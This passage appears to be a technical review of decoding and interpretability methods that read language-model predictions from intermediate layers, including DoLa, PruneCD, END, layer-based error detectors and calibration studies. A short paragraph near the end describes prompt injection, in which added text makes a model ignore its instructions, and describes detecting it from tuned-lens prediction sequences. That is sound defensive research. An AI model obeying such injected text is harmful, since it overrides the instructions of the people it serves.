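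| | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma | JSD to the output (nats) | Top token after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | – |
| Informative layer | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.14 | Olympia |
| Uniform layer | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.69 | Seattle |

Contrasting with the informative layer would correct the answer, because the probability of "Olympia" rises eightfold after that layer. DoLa's rule instead selects the uniform layer, so the mistake remains.

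The method only considers tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability. Otherwise, an implausible token could be chosen because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million, and an easy token could score badly because its probability hardly changed. Chuang and colleagues restrict the choice of layer to one range, which they select on validation data. They also penalise repetition, which the contrasted scores sometimes caused.

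On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy at picking the best answer from 25.6% to 32.2%, but lowered LLaMA 33B's from 31.7% to 30.5%. On GSM8K, the largest LLaMA model improved from 51.2% to 54.0%, while the smallest hardly changed.

### What later tests of DoLa found

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured DoLa's early predictions on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The early predictions had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, about 0.01 below the maximum for the model's vocabulary, compared with 1.37 for the final output. On average, the early and final predictions shared 0.43 of their top 25 tokens.

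In a separate test on TruthfulQA, DoLa's rule consistently selected the lowest candidate layer, although it is designed to adapt its choice to each token. This was layer 16 when the candidates were in the upper half of the model and layer 0 when they were in the lower half.

The readout may cause some of this flatness. Chuang and colleagues' formula applies the output matrix directly to the intermediate state, without the final normalisation. If the code does the same, middle-layer states with small norms will produce small logits. In one example from Yu and colleagues, even the top 25 early logits were below 0.3. Repeating the measurement with normalisation would show how much of the flatness comes from omitting it.

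DoLa raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.3%, as we would expect from a nearly constant correction. But it had a much larger effect on TruthfulQA than a nearly uniform layer should have. When the model wrote its own answers, the share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, and the share of informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

The repetition penalty might explain part of it. In its usual form, it divides a repeated token's positive score by 1.2, so adding a constant to every score can change how the tokens rank. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a uniform early-layer prediction, a repeated token with a probability of 80% scores 9.6 after the penalty, while a new token with a probability of 15% ranks higher at 9.9.

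Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, replaces the early-exit prediction with one from a weakened version of the model. This version skips a few layers whose removal reduces accuracy on TruthfulQA. It runs all the others, including the last ones, where much of the sharpening happens. In their comparison, the weakened model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 nats and shared an average of 15.5 of the top 25 tokens with the full model's.

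PruneCD raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.4%, but on TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.5%. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. This increase exaggerates the gain in knowledge, because the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by an explanation, and the automatic judges counted such answers as both truthful and informative.

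### Following each token separately

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single layer. Their method, END, looks at how each candidate token's probability is distributed over a range of layers:

r_ℓ(v) = p_ℓ(v) / Σ_k p_k(v)

E(v) = −Σ_ℓ r_ℓ(v) ln r_ℓ(v)

The method then multiplies the token's final probability by e^(−λE(v)). E(v) is the entropy for one token across many layers, unlike the entropy of a prediction, which covers many tokens at one layer. E(v) is low when the token's probability rises suddenly, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of factual content.

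Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 50% at each of four layers, while "Olympia" has 1%, 1%, 2% and finally 40%. Their cross-layer entropies are 1.39 and 0.40. With λ = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.125 for "Seattle" and 0.268 for "Olympia", so the correct answer, "Olympia", ranks higher.

END also depends on informative intermediate predictions. If the predictions at every layer before the last were uniform, nearly all of each candidate token's probability, summed across layers, would come from the last layer. Every candidate's cross-layer entropy would then be close to zero, and END would adjust them all alike.

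On Llama 2 7B Chat, END raised TriviaQA accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%, compared with 45.2% for DoLa. On the expert part of FACTOR, where the model must pick the factual continuation of a passage, accuracy was 64.8% with neither method, 66.5% with END and 47.9% with DoLa. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of END and found smaller benefits on newer models. Their version hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA score and reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 61.8%.

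Other methods keep the contrast but choose the layer differently. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose it and reports results at least as good as DoLa's on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes another variant that extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer.

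### Detecting errors from many layers

An early-exit prediction that looks uninformative to a reader can still help a classifier tell whether the model's answer is right. Suppose the entropy at one layer is usually 11.70 nats when the answer is right and 11.74 when it is wrong. Both predictions would look flat, but a classifier trained on thousands of examples could use the difference, especially together with similar differences at other layers.

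*TriLens* and *LLM Microscope* both train such classifiers and measure their success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | *TriLens* | *LLM Microscope* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3, from 7B to 9B | 6, from 3B to 13B |
| Answers | Finished answers that the model reads | Answers that the model writes |
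| Data | HaluEval, SQuAD2, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | TriviaQA, MMLU |
| Information from each layer | Entropy of the attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Entropy of the prediction, and the rank and probability of the output token |
| AUROC | 0.81–0.94 | 0.71–0.94 |
| AUROC of simpler methods | Perplexity: 0.53–0.75. Output entropy: 0.59–0.74 | Asking the model for its confidence: 0.49–0.78 |

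TriLens beat ICR Probe, an earlier detector that tracks updates to the residual stream, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It also averaged an AUROC of 0.85 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, so it doesn't rely entirely on peculiarities of the training dataset.

Some of this comes from the attention and MLP outputs rather than from early-exit predictions in the usual sense, which use the residual stream. With a simple linear classifier, the entropies from the residual stream alone gave an average AUROC of 0.81, and adding those from the attention and MLP outputs raised it to 0.88. Including the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, which DoLa uses to choose a layer, in the full set of features raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001.

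In *LLM Microscope*, errors were about as easy to detect with the tuned lens as with the logit lens, even though the tuned lens translates intermediate states more faithfully. This may be because a classifier can learn to correct for a layer's bias if the bias is consistent.

### Do the layers add anything to the final confidence?

*TriLens* compares its classifier with output confidence on terms that favour the classifier. Perplexity and output entropy are single numbers that need no training, while the classifier learned from labelled examples with 84 to 126 inputs each. Its advantage could come from the intermediate layers, the training, or both. On TriviaQA, the most informative single layer was near the end of the network, where the prediction is already close to the output.

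*LLM Microscope* makes a fairer comparison, between classifiers that used only the final layer and classifiers that used only the earlier layers. For every model, the classifiers using the earlier layers had a higher AUROC. But in the classifier that used all the layers, the final layer's entropy and cross-entropy were the most important inputs. The earlier layers also provide many more inputs, including some from just before the output. Comparing the final layer alone with all the layers together would show more directly what the intermediate predictions add.

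Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Alignment Paradox* that early-exit predictions may add little information about whether an answer is right when the model is very confident. They compared right and wrong answers from Mistral 7B that all had an average token probability of at least 95%. With the logit lens, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed below about 0.3 logits for the first 85% of the layers, then rose above 4. The average curves for this lead were nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

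DoLa didn't help much with such errors either. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, it removed 27 of 324 confident mistakes (8.3%) and kept 97.1% of the correct answers.

These results don't rule out a useful detector. A classifier may separate many individual cases even when the averages overlap, and Huang and colleagues did not test the attention and MLP entropies that TriLens uses. But output confidence can't catch confident mistakes, so researchers should report a detector's accuracy on those mistakes separately.

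### Misleading examples and injected instructions

Middle layers can resist some kinds of misleading context better than the full model. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models text classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label. The researchers decoded each layer with the logit lens and compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, after adjusting for each label's usual probability.

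In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the early layers and usually began to diverge between layers 13 and 14.

| GPT-J, average accuracy on 14 tasks | Full model | Stopping after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Wrong examples | 37.4% | 47.7% |

Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 helped almost as much as stopping at that layer, while removing only the MLPs did very little. Part of the harm came from late heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their wrong labels. Removing five such heads reduced the gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average.

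This is good evidence that late layers can spread errors from the prompt, but the middle layers are affected too. The gap in the table is already 16 percentage points after layer 16, more than half of the final gap of 28 points. Stopping early also helped less in other models. In GPT-NeoX, it raised accuracy with wrong examples only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

Halawi and colleagues compared only the permitted labels, so a layer could score well even if its full prediction was nearly flat, as the middle layer of Llama 2 13B did on MMLU.

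The middle layers may not hold the right answer when a model's final answer is wrong. For confident factual errors, Huang and colleagues found that the right token ranked first less than 4% of the time, and that linear classifiers didn't recover it from the hidden states. This differs from Halawi and colleagues' results, plausibly because their models could often do the task without the misleading examples, whereas a model that never learned a fact has no right answer for a late layer to overwrite.

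Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to the input to make the model ignore its original instructions. They fitted a detector to the sequences of predictions from ordinary prompts, then used it to flag prompts with unusual sequences. This method requires no examples of attacks, but it might also flag a harmless prompt on a new topic. The Jacobian lens, a later method, gives a more specific signal because it can show the words "prompt" and "injection" in Claude's middle layers.

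### How much the projections reveal

A sequence of early-exit predictions can contain information that has little to do with the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models that accept images whether a particular object was in a picture. They then trained linear classifiers to predict other properties of the picture from the hidden states, the tuned lens predictions or the final logits. For the colour of the object in Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 12%, the results were:

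| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% |
| Tuned lens logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% |
| Top final logits, as many as in the tuned lens row | 85% |

The intermediate values for "yes" and "no" reveal much more about the object's colour than the final ones, but the final distribution reveals even more if the classifier can also use less likely tokens. The tuned lens did slightly better for the number of objects in the background. At any single layer, intermediate logits were almost always worse predictors than final ones.

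An error or injection detector that reads intermediate layers may do well because it has more input values, so a fair comparison would give an output-based detector the same number of final logits.

### Confidence from layer to layer

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested whether confidence matches accuracy at each layer. They asked three models to classify news articles as real or fake by answering A or B. To measure calibration, they grouped the predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

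On the original articles, accuracy was near zero until the answer appeared at around layer 22 of 32. The models then became overconfident, and the last layers lowered their confidence, a correction that an early exit could miss. At the final layer, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 86.9% on one dataset, with an average gap of only 1.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

The correction failed on versions of the articles rewritten to imitate other publications, such as fake news in the style of CNN. Confidence stayed near 95% in the upper layers, while accuracy on the most damaging set fell to between 31% and 41%, worse than guessing. In a related test, sensational and emotional rewrites did most of the harm. Singh and colleagues note that such articles might confuse the models on any task, so the problem may not be specific to judging truth.

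Good calibration at an early layer can also be misleading. If a flat prediction gives its top token 1% and is never right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is only one percentage point, which is smaller than the gap at Llama's final layer. These layers may still contain information about the answer even when their accuracy is near zero. The top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of A or B, so comparing only those two letters could give a different result.

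### What a flat readout does not establish

A flat early readout doesn't show that the model is uncertain, since nearly uniform early predictions preceded fairly sharp final outputs in Yu and colleagues' measurements. To support a claim about the model's uncertainty, we should check the final distribution at the same position and whether the model is wrong more often when that distribution is flat. To support a claim about an earlier layer, we would need to train a readout for that layer and test its calibration on new text. If its prediction is still flat, the layer's state contains little information about the next token that this kind of readout can use.

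A model may have the answer even when its early-exit prediction is flat. A simple check is to compare only the plausible answers, as Halawi and colleagues did. A trained classifier can detect information in other forms, but it needs a control to check that it hasn't learned to do the task on its own.

Activation patching, which Gupta and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions, would give stronger evidence that the answer is absent at a given layer. If patching a later layer's state into another prompt carries over the original answer, but patching this layer's state doesn't, the state at this position probably doesn't yet determine the answer. Earlier positions would need the same test.

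A flat or changing prediction does not necessarily mean that the model is still deliberating. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the tuned lens switched between "yes" and "no" more often when images were noisy or the object was less noticeable, and suggested that this reflects longer deliberation. But when the two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change unrelated to the question can reverse their order.

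To support the claim, we would need to find a competing answer or an intermediate result in the middle layers, change it, and see whether the final answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.
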